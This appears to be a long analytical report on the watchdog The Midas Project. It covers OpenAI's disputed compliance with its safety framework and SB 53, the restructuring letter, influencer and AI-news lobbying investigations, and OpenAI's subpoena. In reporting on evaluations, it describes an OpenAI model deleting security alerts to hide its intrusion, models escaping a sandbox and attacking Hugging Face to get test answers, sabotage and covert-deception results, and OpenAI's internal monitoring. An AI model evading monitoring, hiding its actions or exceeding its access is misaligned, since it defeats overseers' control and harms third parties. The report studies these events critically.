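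Most of the safeguards OpenAI then described were against misuse by customers. It had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, built a system to detect dangerous conversations, and required some heavy users to verify their identity. It described less protection against misaligned behaviour inside the company. OpenAI monitored its employees' use of Codex, but this ran separately from the model's work and could not stop a harmful action as it happened. OpenAI acknowledged that such monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which it sets out its safeguards and the evidence that they work.

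The Midas Project concluded that OpenAI had deployed the model without the misalignment safeguards called for by the rating OpenAI had given it. Gallagher contrasts the promise in the system card's introduction with the admission on page 29. The contrast might also support a charge that OpenAI misled the public, but that would be harder to prove because OpenAI disclosed the weakness in the same document.

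The accusation depends on the Preparedness Framework being the document OpenAI must follow under SB 53. When Fortune asked OpenAI about the accusation, the company defended its reading of that framework, and the article does not report any claim that a different document applied. That was a possible objection, because Anthropic had written a separate framework for the state.

### Two readings of the same table

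OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. The wording could suggest that every model rated High for cybersecurity needed the misalignment safeguards for internal use. OpenAI had meant to require them only when this capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack.

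The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's column describing the risk. A model with long-range autonomy that could also bypass OpenAI's sandboxes (isolated test environments) or monitoring might leave the company unable to track any other danger. The column listing the required safeguards doesn't mention autonomy.

| | High cyber capability is enough | Both conditions must hold |
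|---|---|---|
| Who reads it this way | The Midas Project | OpenAI |
| Best support in the text | The safeguards column has no condition about autonomy | The risk column links the danger to autonomy |
| What it means for GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI needed the safeguards before using the model internally on a large scale | OpenAI needed them only if the model had long-range autonomy |
| What would show a violation | Inadequate safeguards | Inadequate safeguards and a model that could act alone for long periods |

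The wording supports the group's reading. OpenAI put other conditions next to the requirements, such as "for external deployment" and "for large-scale internal deployment", so it could easily have added one about autonomy. A second table has an entry for long-range autonomy, under which an autonomous model with a High rating in any category, including cybersecurity, needs a report on misalignment safeguards. On OpenAI's reading, the cybersecurity requirement adds little to this entry. OpenAI could answer that the second table lists only "potential" responses, while the first contains firm requirements.

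OpenAI's reading fits the safeguard's purpose better. The safeguard addresses the risk described beside it, and a model that needs constant human direction is unlikely to evade the company's controls and stay hidden. There is also some evidence that the text is ambiguous. When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, ten months before the dispute, one commentator who read it closely thought that a High rating for cybersecurity "probably" triggered the misalignment safeguards. They added that long-range autonomy might turn out to be the crucial trigger, because the text was unclear.

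The two readings are also closer in practice than they appear. Appendix C.2, which the disputed line cites, lists several ways to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. One is to test the model's long-range autonomy and show that it cannot act on its own. So even on the group's reading, OpenAI might have met the requirement without building anything new, if it had good enough evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act on its own.

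The two readings differ mainly in the burden of proof. On the group's reading, OpenAI had to show that the model was safe to use internally, either because it could not act alone or for some other reason, while OpenAI's reading required it to show this only once there was evidence that the model could act alone.

### Whether GPT-5.3-Codex could act alone

An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities". The company based this on proxy tests, such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes tasks through a computer's command line. It also relied on the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that oversees the framework. In the system card, OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy.

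The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure its model lacked long-range autonomy. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group pointed to the company's previous, less advanced model, which had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a good reason to doubt OpenAI's confidence, but it doesn't establish that either model had long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it. The best model on a benchmark may still be unable to carry out a serious cyberattack without help.

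The system card contains more direct evidence for the group's claim. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one simulation, the model set off too many alarms to finish the task. It then found a key in a log file, used it to get into the security system and deleted the alerts. After OpenAI fixed this flaw in the test, the model kept trying similar tricks. Testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also saw it make progress on difficult problems over tens of hours.

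Other results support OpenAI. The simulated networks were easier targets than well-defended real ones, and one success in 16 attempts counted as a pass. Irregular, a security company, gave a near-final version of the model challenges that required planning and carrying out attacks with several stages. The model solved none of them. In Irregular's other tests, the model often asked for hints or gave up, although it had been told not to, and the testers had to restart it, which should not be necessary for a model with long-range autonomy.

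On this evidence, an expert could reasonably conclude that GPT-5.3-Codex fell short of OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy. But OpenAI used different standards of proof for cybersecurity and autonomy. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had not seen enough evidence of it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards even on its own reading.

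Another reason for caution is that OpenAI's framework treats any one-time test of a model as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better techniques may bring out more. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1 on its sabotage tasks, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo noted that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability to cause harm. Because Apollo had told the model to commit the sabotage, the scores measure its skill rather than its inclination. Apollo also found low but nonzero rates of covert deception.

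### How OpenAI, its critics and the state responded

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It said that The Midas Project had misread the framework, but also that the wording was ambiguous. Both can be true if OpenAI did not clearly write what it meant. But SB 53 obliges OpenAI to comply with the framework it published, and outsiders cannot check what it meant to write.

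Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, rejected the explanation, writing on X that OpenAI seemed to be calling the criteria ambiguous "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan or update it before the release". He had read the documents, he added, and "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, came to the same conclusion. Adler's view carries some weight because he had studied the framework before this dispute and was happy overall with the 2025 revision. But Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a question before a company releases a model.

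The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release. This would have been fairly easy, since SB 53 lets developers revise their frameworks openly. Johnston called the potential violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He is right that OpenAI could easily have avoided the problem. But if OpenAI could have made the same conduct lawful by editing a table, a ruling against it would show that it had not followed its rules, but not whether anyone had been in danger.

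The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety and transparency. It would not comment on any potential or ongoing investigation, including whether one existed.

On 10 February, the date of the article, Fortune changed its headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation. It also moved OpenAI's claim of compliance higher in the story and clarified the intent of the company's note in the system card. Fortune did not withdraw the story, which still opens with the group's allegation that OpenAI may have broken the law.

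### The case after the Hugging Face attack

It is unclear whether the Attorney General has investigated. The office refuses to confirm or deny anything, so its silence is weak evidence either way. It is also unclear whether OpenAI has rewritten the disputed line, as it promised to do in a future version of the framework. A rewrite would settle the company's obligations only from then on, not in February.

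The dispute returned to the news in July 2026, after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack and had turned off their usual safety filters. The models escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown flaw and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. The framework's risk column describes a model escaping a sandbox as one of the dangers.

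Johnston connected this to the February case in an interview for *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026). He said that OpenAI had defended itself by saying GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but that the model that hacked Hugging Face clearly had it, "so where are the safeguards now".

This argument is stronger than the group's February one because it holds under either reading of the table. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, as High for cybersecurity, and the models attacked another company without human direction. Nolan writes that the models reportedly operated independently for days, while KQED describes more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. The difference hardly matters here because OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy has no minimum time.

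The attack doesn't settle the February claim, though, because it involved newer models and is only weak evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do five months earlier. It also doesn't by itself prove a new violation. OpenAI might argue that a test is not a "large-scale internal deployment", or that it had the required safeguards and they failed.

Johnston made a second accusation in July. He thought that, on a plain reading, the models had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified strong enough safeguards. But Johnston acknowledged that the definition of Critical left room for dispute. One route to that level requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models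 were Critical.

In her July article, Nolan calls the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment and not a legal requirement. This is misleading because California has required OpenAI to comply with its published framework since January. It also conflicts with her February article, in which she called the commitments legally binding.

KQED addressed a different part of SB 53, the duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack, because nobody had been killed or injured, there was no catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. That exclusion may not apply, because it covers evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer and get around its controls, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. The duty to report an incident is also separate from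 the duty to follow a framework, so an attack that a company doesn't have to report can still be evidence that it broke its own rules.

OpenAI's monitoring has changed since February. In August, OpenAI described a system for its later model Astra that monitors all uses of the model as an agent, including in training and testing, and can interrupt risky activity. This is much closer to what The Midas Project had found missing, though there is no sign that the group's complaint prompted the change. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the new urgency to the Hugging Face attack, early evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, and rapid progress in OpenAI's own research.

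Later that month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. As Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, the company wanted the state to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought the safeguards might be needed anyway. If adopted, the proposal would require this monitoring even when a developer's own framework did not.

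## The open letter to OpenAI and the investigations of industry lobbying

OpenAI made its oldest public promise in 2015, before any safety framework existed, when it began as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do most human work, benefits all of humanity. When it added a commercial subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, the nonprofit kept control and had a right to any profits above a cap. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end this arrangement and make the nonprofit a minority shareholder that ran charitable projects.

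The Midas Project responded in June 2025 with The OpenAI Files, which it published with the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies. The collection drew on hundreds of sources about OpenAI's governance, leadership and culture, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Its main value was in gathering existing reports and insider accounts in one place. The Midas Project tracks companies' pledges, so it had reason to act when the restructuring threatened to weaken OpenAI's legal duty to keep its founding promise.

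### Seven questions about the restructuring

The open letter appeared on 4 August 2025, after OpenAI had said that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The organisers thought OpenAI's plans were too opaque for anyone to tell what that meant. Encode (2025) names the organisers as The Midas Project, the lead writers of an earlier protest called Not For Private Gain, and EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 philanthropic, labour and nonprofit organisations.

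More than 100 people and groups had signed the letter when it came out, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, the actor Stephen Fry and nine former OpenAI team members. The Midas Project later put the total at more than 10,000. The signatories asked for "at least a basic level of transparency" about the legal effects of OpenAI's restructuring, as quoted in Futurism's *Demand and Deliver*, but did not ask the company to cancel it. Johnston said it was time for the company's leaders to "show the receipts".

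OpenAI does not appear to have answered the seven questions publicly. According to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, it had already told the attorney general in May that the nonprofit's board could fire the new company's directors, which partly answered one of the questions before the letter was published. OpenAI also sent The Midas Project a subpoena that year.

OpenAI completed its new structure on 28 October 2025, which answered several of the questions. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had agreed not to object after OpenAI made 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain had opposed the restructuring and still thought it conflicted with OpenAI's mission, but its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the final version a substantial improvement on the original plan.

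| Subject of the question | The structure of October 2025 | Settled? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to put the mission first | Directors must consider only the mission in safety and security decisions, but not in other decisions | Yes, with a narrower duty |
| The nonprofit's power | It appoints the company's directors and can halt a model's release, but no longer manages the business | Mostly; the full extent of its safety powers is not public |
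| Board members' financial conflicts | Most of the company's directors must be independent, but its board decides who qualifies | No |
| Caps on investors' profits | The nonprofit gave up its right to profits above the cap for a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the company's value rises tenfold | Yes, though the number of extra shares is undisclosed |
| Commercial use of AGI | The nonprofit lost its right to govern AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology now cover it | Yes, in favour of commercial use |
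| OpenAI's charter | The company adopted the charter as its principles, but did not write its promise to help a safer rival into its certificate of incorporation | Partly |
| The operating agreement between the nonprofit and its subsidiary | A new corporation replaced the subsidiary | Largely overtaken |

It is hard to credit the letter with these terms. The attorneys general had legal power over the nonprofit and were examining the plan before the letter, and Not For Private Gain had sent its own objections in May. The letter may have made it harder for anyone to settle the matter quietly, but there is no direct evidence that it changed any particular clause.

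Some of the answers have also become less certain. OpenAI's charter contains a promise to help a safer rival, but the company omitted it from its 2026 principles. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI whether it still stood by the promise.

The same update gives mixed evidence on whether the nonprofit uses its powers. Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. But there was no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired staff to help oversee the company. Kolter was also still the only director on the nonprofit's board who was not also on the company's, although OpenAI had agreed to have a second within a year, so the letter's question about conflicts of interest remains unresolved. In July 2026, EyesOnOpenAI complained in Fortune (2026) of "undisclosed conflicts" and asked the federal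 securities regulator to make OpenAI disclose its governance risks to investors before it goes public.

Not For Private Gain also criticises the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53. It is narrower than the Preparedness Framework and mostly covers models released outside the company. Gallagher had criticised Anthropic for a similar move. If California now enforces the new framework instead, Nolan had grounds to call the Preparedness Framework voluntary in July, and Johnston's complaint that month that OpenAI had ignored it would carry less legal weight. The Midas Project's February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex came before the change.

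### From company policies to political influence

In 2026 The Midas Project focused much more on how the AI industry tries to influence politics. By March, it listed Model Republic first among its initiatives and described part of its work as efforts to "counter corporate propaganda".

Investigating lobbying is a natural extension of checking promises. If only the law can bind every company, as Gallagher had argued, a watchdog also has to care about who shapes the law. In *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, Johnston argued that the public could not easily find out who does. An American television advertisement against a bill must name its sponsor, and political committees must report their spending, but an influencer's paid post can look exactly like a sincere opinion.

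The new subject is also harder to investigate because the contracts behind covert campaigns are private, whereas anyone can compare two versions of a safety framework. Model Republic has therefore had to use posts, website code and client lists to guess who paid.

### Similar posts against a bill on AI chips

On 15 January 2026, conservative influencers on X began attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that would let Congress block exports of advanced AI chips to American adversaries. The day before, President Trump had formally approved Nvidia's sale of a powerful chip to China. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) collects posts that twelve accounts, several with more than a million followers, published within about 27 hours.

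Eight of the accounts wrote about winning or losing the "AI race", and seven warned that the bill would "strip" Trump of power. Those phrases are common in politics, so their repetition is weak evidence of copying. But two accounts used the same phrase, "Democrats and their Deep State partners", and two wrote "AI" with a lowercase L in place of the capital I, a mistake that is hard to make without copying. The second post with the typo appeared about three hours after the first, so its author could have copied the first post rather than a shared brief.

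The influencers' factual errors are better evidence of a common source. Several called the bill a Democratic project, although its sponsor and all its cosponsors were Republicans. People who had read the bill separately would be unlikely to make the same mistake on the same day.

It is less clear that anyone paid for the posts. Model Republic suspected Influenceable, a firm that pays conservative influencers, because several of the accounts had promoted films or defended a politician that the firm was also promoting. Nvidia was the most obvious beneficiary, and its chief executive had publicly opposed the bill, but this shows only that it had a motive. Model Republic acknowledged that another organisation, or none, might have been involved, and that the influencers might just have shared talking points. Techdirt's *Right Wing Influencers Caught Copy Pasting Identical Rants Against New AI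 Regulations* called the suspicion about Influenceable "a reasonable guess", which seems fair.

Nvidia, Influenceable and the nine account holders the group could reach did not respond. The group had written to them on a Friday night and published the next day, so their silence means little.

A month later, Johnston found seven similar posts from five accounts against a Florida bill to regulate large data centres. These also appeared within 27 hours, the last of them on the night before a committee vote. The committee passed the bill 24 to 1. He had also learned that Gentry Gevers, one of the twelve influencers in January, was a recruiter for Influenceable. This was the best evidence yet of a connection to the firm, but he wrote that it was "not a smoking gun".

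The Florida evidence is otherwise weaker than the January evidence. Only one account took part in both campaigns. Four of the five accounts had promoted *Sound of Freedom*, a film that Influenceable marketed to conservatives, but conservative influencers might well have praised it for free. Some of the posts open with phrases like "Absolutely spot on", which suggests their writers were replying to an earlier post and could have picked up its wording.

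### A news site without reporters

The April investigation began when Nathan Calvin of Encode received an email from a "Michael Chen", who wanted comments for an article about an AI bill in Tennessee. According to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*, the email contained loaded questions and offered only a written exchange. Calvin forwarded a screenshot to Johnston.

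Chen claimed to work for The Wire by Acutus, a news site that named no editors or reporters and had published 94 articles since 29 December 2025. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston ran every article through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text. Pangram classed 69% as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated, and three articles as written by humans.

Detectors can be wrong, but the site's own code also suggested that its articles were written with AI. The publicly visible code included a button labelled "Generate Story Draft", a box for background information for the AI to use, and another for questions for an "AI interviewer" to ask. The site had also left its article database open to the public. Its records showed that the operators typically took 44 seconds to settle all the problems raised by an automated review of an article, then published it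 ten seconds later. For 42 of the 94 articles, the review's overall verdict was still that the article needed revision.

This is strong evidence that AI wrote most of the site. It also makes it likely that Chen was a program, though Johnston called his own account of how the site worked his "best guess".

His evidence about who ran and paid for the site was less direct. Only four posts on X linked to it, and Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. The site had quoted Hynes as an expert and published articles that favoured Novus's clients. One of those clients was Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm whose chief executive had co-founded Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums). The super PAC's main funders are OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment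 firm Andreessen Horowitz.

From this, Johnston inferred that Leading the Future might be using Acutus to spread its message. He prefaced this with "If I'm right", but the headline was stronger: "OpenAI's super PAC appears to be funding it".

The link to Novus is fairly convincing because several kinds of evidence support it. The inference from Novus to a particular client is weaker, since a client list doesn't show what each client paid for. Only about 15% of the articles concerned AI, and many of the others favoured drug companies, cryptocurrency firms or Republican Senate candidates. That mix would fit a firm using one site to serve many clients. The headline also blurred the difference between OpenAI and a committee funded partly by OpenAI's president.

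Leading the Future replied that it had not known about the platform and did not use it, and pointed to a third-party vendor, as quoted by Obsolete. The reply denied the main charge but supported Johnston's theory better than the client list had, because the committee would have had little reason to mention a vendor unconnected to the site. Johnston does not mention in his article asking Novus or Leading the Future for comment before publishing. If he had asked, he might have been able to publish the denial and investigate the vendor at the same time.

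OpenAI distanced itself too. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026), Acutus had still published nothing new by early August. This is the clearest practical result of any Model Republic investigation, though a small one. Johnston had found almost no sign that anyone read the site, and a commenter on his article thought it was deceptive but "largely inconsequential". The people Acutus had interviewed under false pretences probably had the best reason to complain.

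Some readers took the accusation beyond the evidence. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* described a "trail of ownership" that appeared to lead back to OpenAI, but Johnston had suggested that the super PAC funded the site, not that OpenAI owned it.

The investigation also involved company policy, the group's earlier focus. OpenAI bans the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying. It had removed persuasion from its safety framework in 2025. Johnston saw Acutus as the kind of influence campaign that OpenAI once treated as a major risk. But he could only speculate that the site used OpenAI's models, so he had not shown that anyone broke the company's rules.

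### Anonymous accounts and Leading the Future

A week after the Acutus article, Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED on Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future. Build American AI was courting left-leaning lifestyle influencers for advertisements that did not disclose who had paid for them, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026). The report made Model Republic's general suspicion about covert influencer campaigns more plausible, but it concerned a different audience and doesn't establish who was behind the posts in January and February.

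Lorenz then worked with The Midas Project on an investigation, published by early June, of anonymous accounts that attacked critics of the AI industry. According to The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, the accounts made personal attacks on lawmakers and advocates and used pictures of people with Down syndrome to mock opponents. Almost everyone who amplified them was affiliated with Leading the Future, including its leader, Josh Vlasto. Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, also amplified them.

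Amplifying an account shows approval, or at least poor judgement, but not who runs or pays for it. The Tech Oversight Project's headline says that Leading the Future funded the accounts, while its summary claims only that they were "tied to people connected to" the committee. The organisation had published The OpenAI Files with The Midas Project a year earlier, so it is not an independent judge of the evidence.

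It quotes OpenAI's political strategist, Chris Lehane, telling reporters "That's not OpenAI". He had said this weeks earlier, so he was not responding to the findings about the accounts. The Tech Oversight Project found the distinction unconvincing because Lehane had conceived the super PAC and OpenAI's president had funded it. Those ties make it reasonable to ask what OpenAI knew, but they don't show that the company directed the accounts.

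Johnston also had a personal stake in the subject. In April he had written that an anonymous account, which he connected to the same political network, was attacking him with AI-generated posts. This gave him first-hand knowledge of the tactic but also a reason to think the worst of the people he suspected, so working with an outside journalist was a sensible precaution.

### Video, the policy log and the tracker

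The group has also turned to YouTube videos, made by Leighton Woodhouse, which can reach people who would never read a comparison of two safety frameworks. But video is less suited to the detailed evidence that the group's accusations depend on, such as the exact wording of a table.

The Midas Project continued its older work after the political investigations began. Gallagher used evidence from Watchtower in an article that covered Anthropic's decision of 24 February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause. The log was therefore still in use around then, after the first influencer investigation, though this doesn't show how regularly the group has added entries since. Johnston was still checking OpenAI's conduct against the company's safety framework in July.

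The Midas Project seems to have given the Seoul Tracker less attention. The tracker's latest clearly dated grades are from February 2025, eleven months before the first influencer investigation, so the political work can't explain why the group published no newer grades in those months. In March 2026, the group was still promoting the tracker, but listed it below Model Republic, the open letter and The OpenAI Files.

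## How companies, journalists and researchers received the work

Most people who know about the group's findings probably learned of them from the news, not from Watchtower or the Seoul Tracker. Journalists have relied on The Midas Project mainly for tips, and some checked its claims much more carefully than others. Researchers have cited the group less often. Companies have mostly disputed or ignored its claims, although Anthropic once corrected its website. OpenAI demanded the group's records as part of a lawsuit.

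### How much journalists checked

A cyber-policy website ran The Midas Project's press release on the Seoul grades as an article, with no sign that it had checked the claims. It kept the release's closing description of the group as "working to ensure that AI technology benefits everybody", which readers could easily have mistaken for a journalist's own words.

OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, a summary of a longer news report, credits the Midas Project with discovering the deletion of the White House commitments. It also reports that Anthropic seemed to have given no notice and had not immediately answered a request for comment. Neither this summary nor the article in People of Color in Tech describes comparing the old page with the new one.

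Wiggers did more independent work for his TechCrunch article on xAI's missed deadline. He reported that xAI had not acknowledged the delay on its official channels, and cited a separate study in which SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, called xAI's risk management "very weak". But he credited The Midas Project with the criticisms that xAI's draft covered only future models and didn't explain how xAI would choose and apply safeguards.

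Fortune's reporting was the most thorough, and it covered the most serious accusation, that OpenAI had broken California's law. Fortune got responses from both the company and the Attorney General's office before reporting the claim.

When journalists check a claim only lightly, it does little harm if readers can verify the claim themselves, as they could with xAI's deadline. The bigger risk is that readers mistake several articles for independent confirmations when all of them rely on one comparison by one small group.

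### Use by researchers and other trackers

The United Nations telecommunications agency cited the Seoul Tracker in its 2025 report on AI governance. In July 2025, a grant applicant proposed building websites to track how AI companies followed the European Union's code of practice and how close their models were to dangerous thresholds. The applicant listed the Seoul Tracker, AI Lab Watch and SaferAI's ratings as existing work, and another person suggested adding Watchtower.

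There is little sign that researchers have analysed Watchtower's entries as data, for example to calculate how often companies weaken their policies. Gaps in what the group discloses about the log would make that difficult. Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments from public evidence they gathered themselves. They recommend backing future pledges with "mechanisms for public verification", which supports The Midas Project's basic premise.

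People who checked the group's accusations against a company's own documents have given it stronger support than articles that repeated the claims. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler both checked OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and agreed with the group's reading, though Mowshowitz is a harsh critic of OpenAI's lobbying and not a neutral judge of the company.

### Corrections, disputes and silence

Anthropic promised in March 2025 to fix its list of commitments. This is the only clear case of a company admitting that The Midas Project had found a mistake. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of its framework, and Google defended its testing of Deep Think.

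xAI also rejected an accusation, over a rule it had just written. According to Gallagher, its policy of August 2025 said that xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company replied that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher answered that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with a model that acts for its user, as coding agents do.

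Her answer is a good argument for applying the rule to coding models, but whether xAI broke the rule depends on the policy's wording. The phrase "may utilize" weakens the case that xAI had made a firm promise. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just under the limit. The score alone doesn't establish whether the model was more honest or xAI had trained it with the test in mind.

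Other companies said little or nothing. Google had not responded to the group's finding about the company's diversity wording when news of it appeared, and Cognition mostly ignored the group's campaign against it.

### OpenAI's subpoena

On the evening of 19 August 2025, fifteen days after the open letter about OpenAI's restructuring, a man knocked on the door of Johnston's home in Oklahoma with two subpoenas (legal demands for evidence), one for Johnston and one for The Midas Project. Johnston was in California, so he received them by email. Field (2025) reported this for The Verge in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Later retellings are less exact. Landymore, in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*, puts the event in October.

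OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its litigation with Elon Musk, a co-founder who had sued the company in 2024. It demanded the names of all the group's funders, with the amount and date of each contribution, and every document about OpenAI's governance or structure, including possible changes to them. Johnston said that in practice this meant listing every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring. The OpenAI Files had drawn on confidential conversations with former employees, so full compliance could have identified some of them to the company they had criticised.

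OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas in posts on X, which Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reproduced in *OpenAI #15*. Kwon wrote that after Musk sued, several organisations, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring. He said this raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating. He also said that requests for "all" documents were standard and that lawyers normally negotiate them down.

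Johnston replied that the group was 19 months old and had never spoken to Musk or taken his money. He told Field that its tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 for the previous year, so "if Musk were funding us, he'd have to be very thrifty about it". No public evidence contradicts him. Johnston founded the group in the year that Musk sued, but its first campaign was against Cognition. Three months before the subpoena, it had also publicised the deadline missed by xAI, Musk's own AI company, which a front for Musk would have had little reason to do.

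In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, OpenAI attorney Ann O'Leary asked more broadly whether the backers of the company's critics held stakes in its competitors. This was a better question to ask about The Midas Project than the one about Musk, because Jaan Tallinn, the donor behind its largest early grant, had invested in Anthropic. But Johnston had mentioned the grant in a public appeal for donations, so OpenAI could have found it without a subpoena.

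OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of it, including The Midas Project, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Encode, another of them, had filed a brief in Musk's case, which gave OpenAI some reason to ask about its involvement. Michael Page, a former litigator and former OpenAI employee, pointed out that The Midas Project had not filed one. Page had worked with several of the subpoenaed groups on a letter against the restructuring, but legal experts without that connection also had doubts. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how the information would be relevant. In August, a judge who had allowed OpenAI to gather evidence on related matters said the court was reconsidering because of the scope of the company's demands.

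This doesn't prove that OpenAI set out to intimidate anyone. The journalist Timothy Lee said that in 20 years of covering such cases he had never heard of a company behaving like this. He thought it plausible that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and supervised them poorly, though he did not think that would be much better. Kwon defended the subpoena to Encode as "a routine step in litigation" rather than blaming the lawyers for going too far.

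The subpoena weighed heavily on Johnston, then the group's only employee. He found a lawyer and, as of October, had avoided handing over everything OpenAI wanted. But every insurer he approached refused to cover the group, and at least one explicitly cited the dispute. In *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, he suggested that making an organisation uninsurable was another way to limit its speech. A jury decided in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The verdict depended on when Musk had learned of OpenAI's plans, not on who funded the company's critics.

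### Objections to the group's approach

Johnston had worried that public attacks would polarise the staff of AI companies and turn them against safety work. The reaction inside OpenAI gives some reason for optimism. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote of the company's tactics that "this doesn't seem great", although he thought saying so might put his career at risk. He did not seem to think that being loyal to OpenAI meant being hostile to its critics.

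But Achiam was only one employee, and he was objecting to OpenAI's treatment of Encode, not endorsing The Midas Project's methods. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, another critic of the subpoenas, suspected that OpenAI was blaming Musk internally for concerns that many people shared. If so, some employees may have dismissed the group without looking at its evidence. A staff survey would be much better evidence of employees' views than a few posts on X, but there doesn't seem to be one.

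Another possible objection is that reporting policy edits punishes the companies that publish the most, since a company with no safety framework can't weaken one. No company appears to have publicly raised this objection against the group. Precise promises also make a company easier to accuse. xAI would have been harder to accuse if its policy had promised only "appropriate honesty" instead of a limit of 50%. A sensible company might therefore publish less or write more vaguely.

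The Seoul Tracker partly addresses this problem by giving a bad grade to a company that publishes nothing, and California now requires large developers to publish frameworks. Neither the tracker nor the requirement does much to discourage vague frameworks. The group could reduce the problem by visibly crediting companies for precise promises, including those they later break.

Mistral made a related complaint about the Future of Life Institute's index, telling Axios that the institute's approach penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers can adjust the models and build in their own safety controls. This might justify a higher mark for Mistral's safeguards, but it is a poor defence against a low grade in the Seoul Tracker, because Mistral had promised to publish a framework, which its customers could not do for it.

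The grades are also subjective, as Johnston acknowledged. The institute's seven outside reviewers and several other assessors found many of the same weaknesses, which is the best reply to this criticism. But their agreement about the industry as a whole doesn't show that a particular company deserved a C rather than a B.

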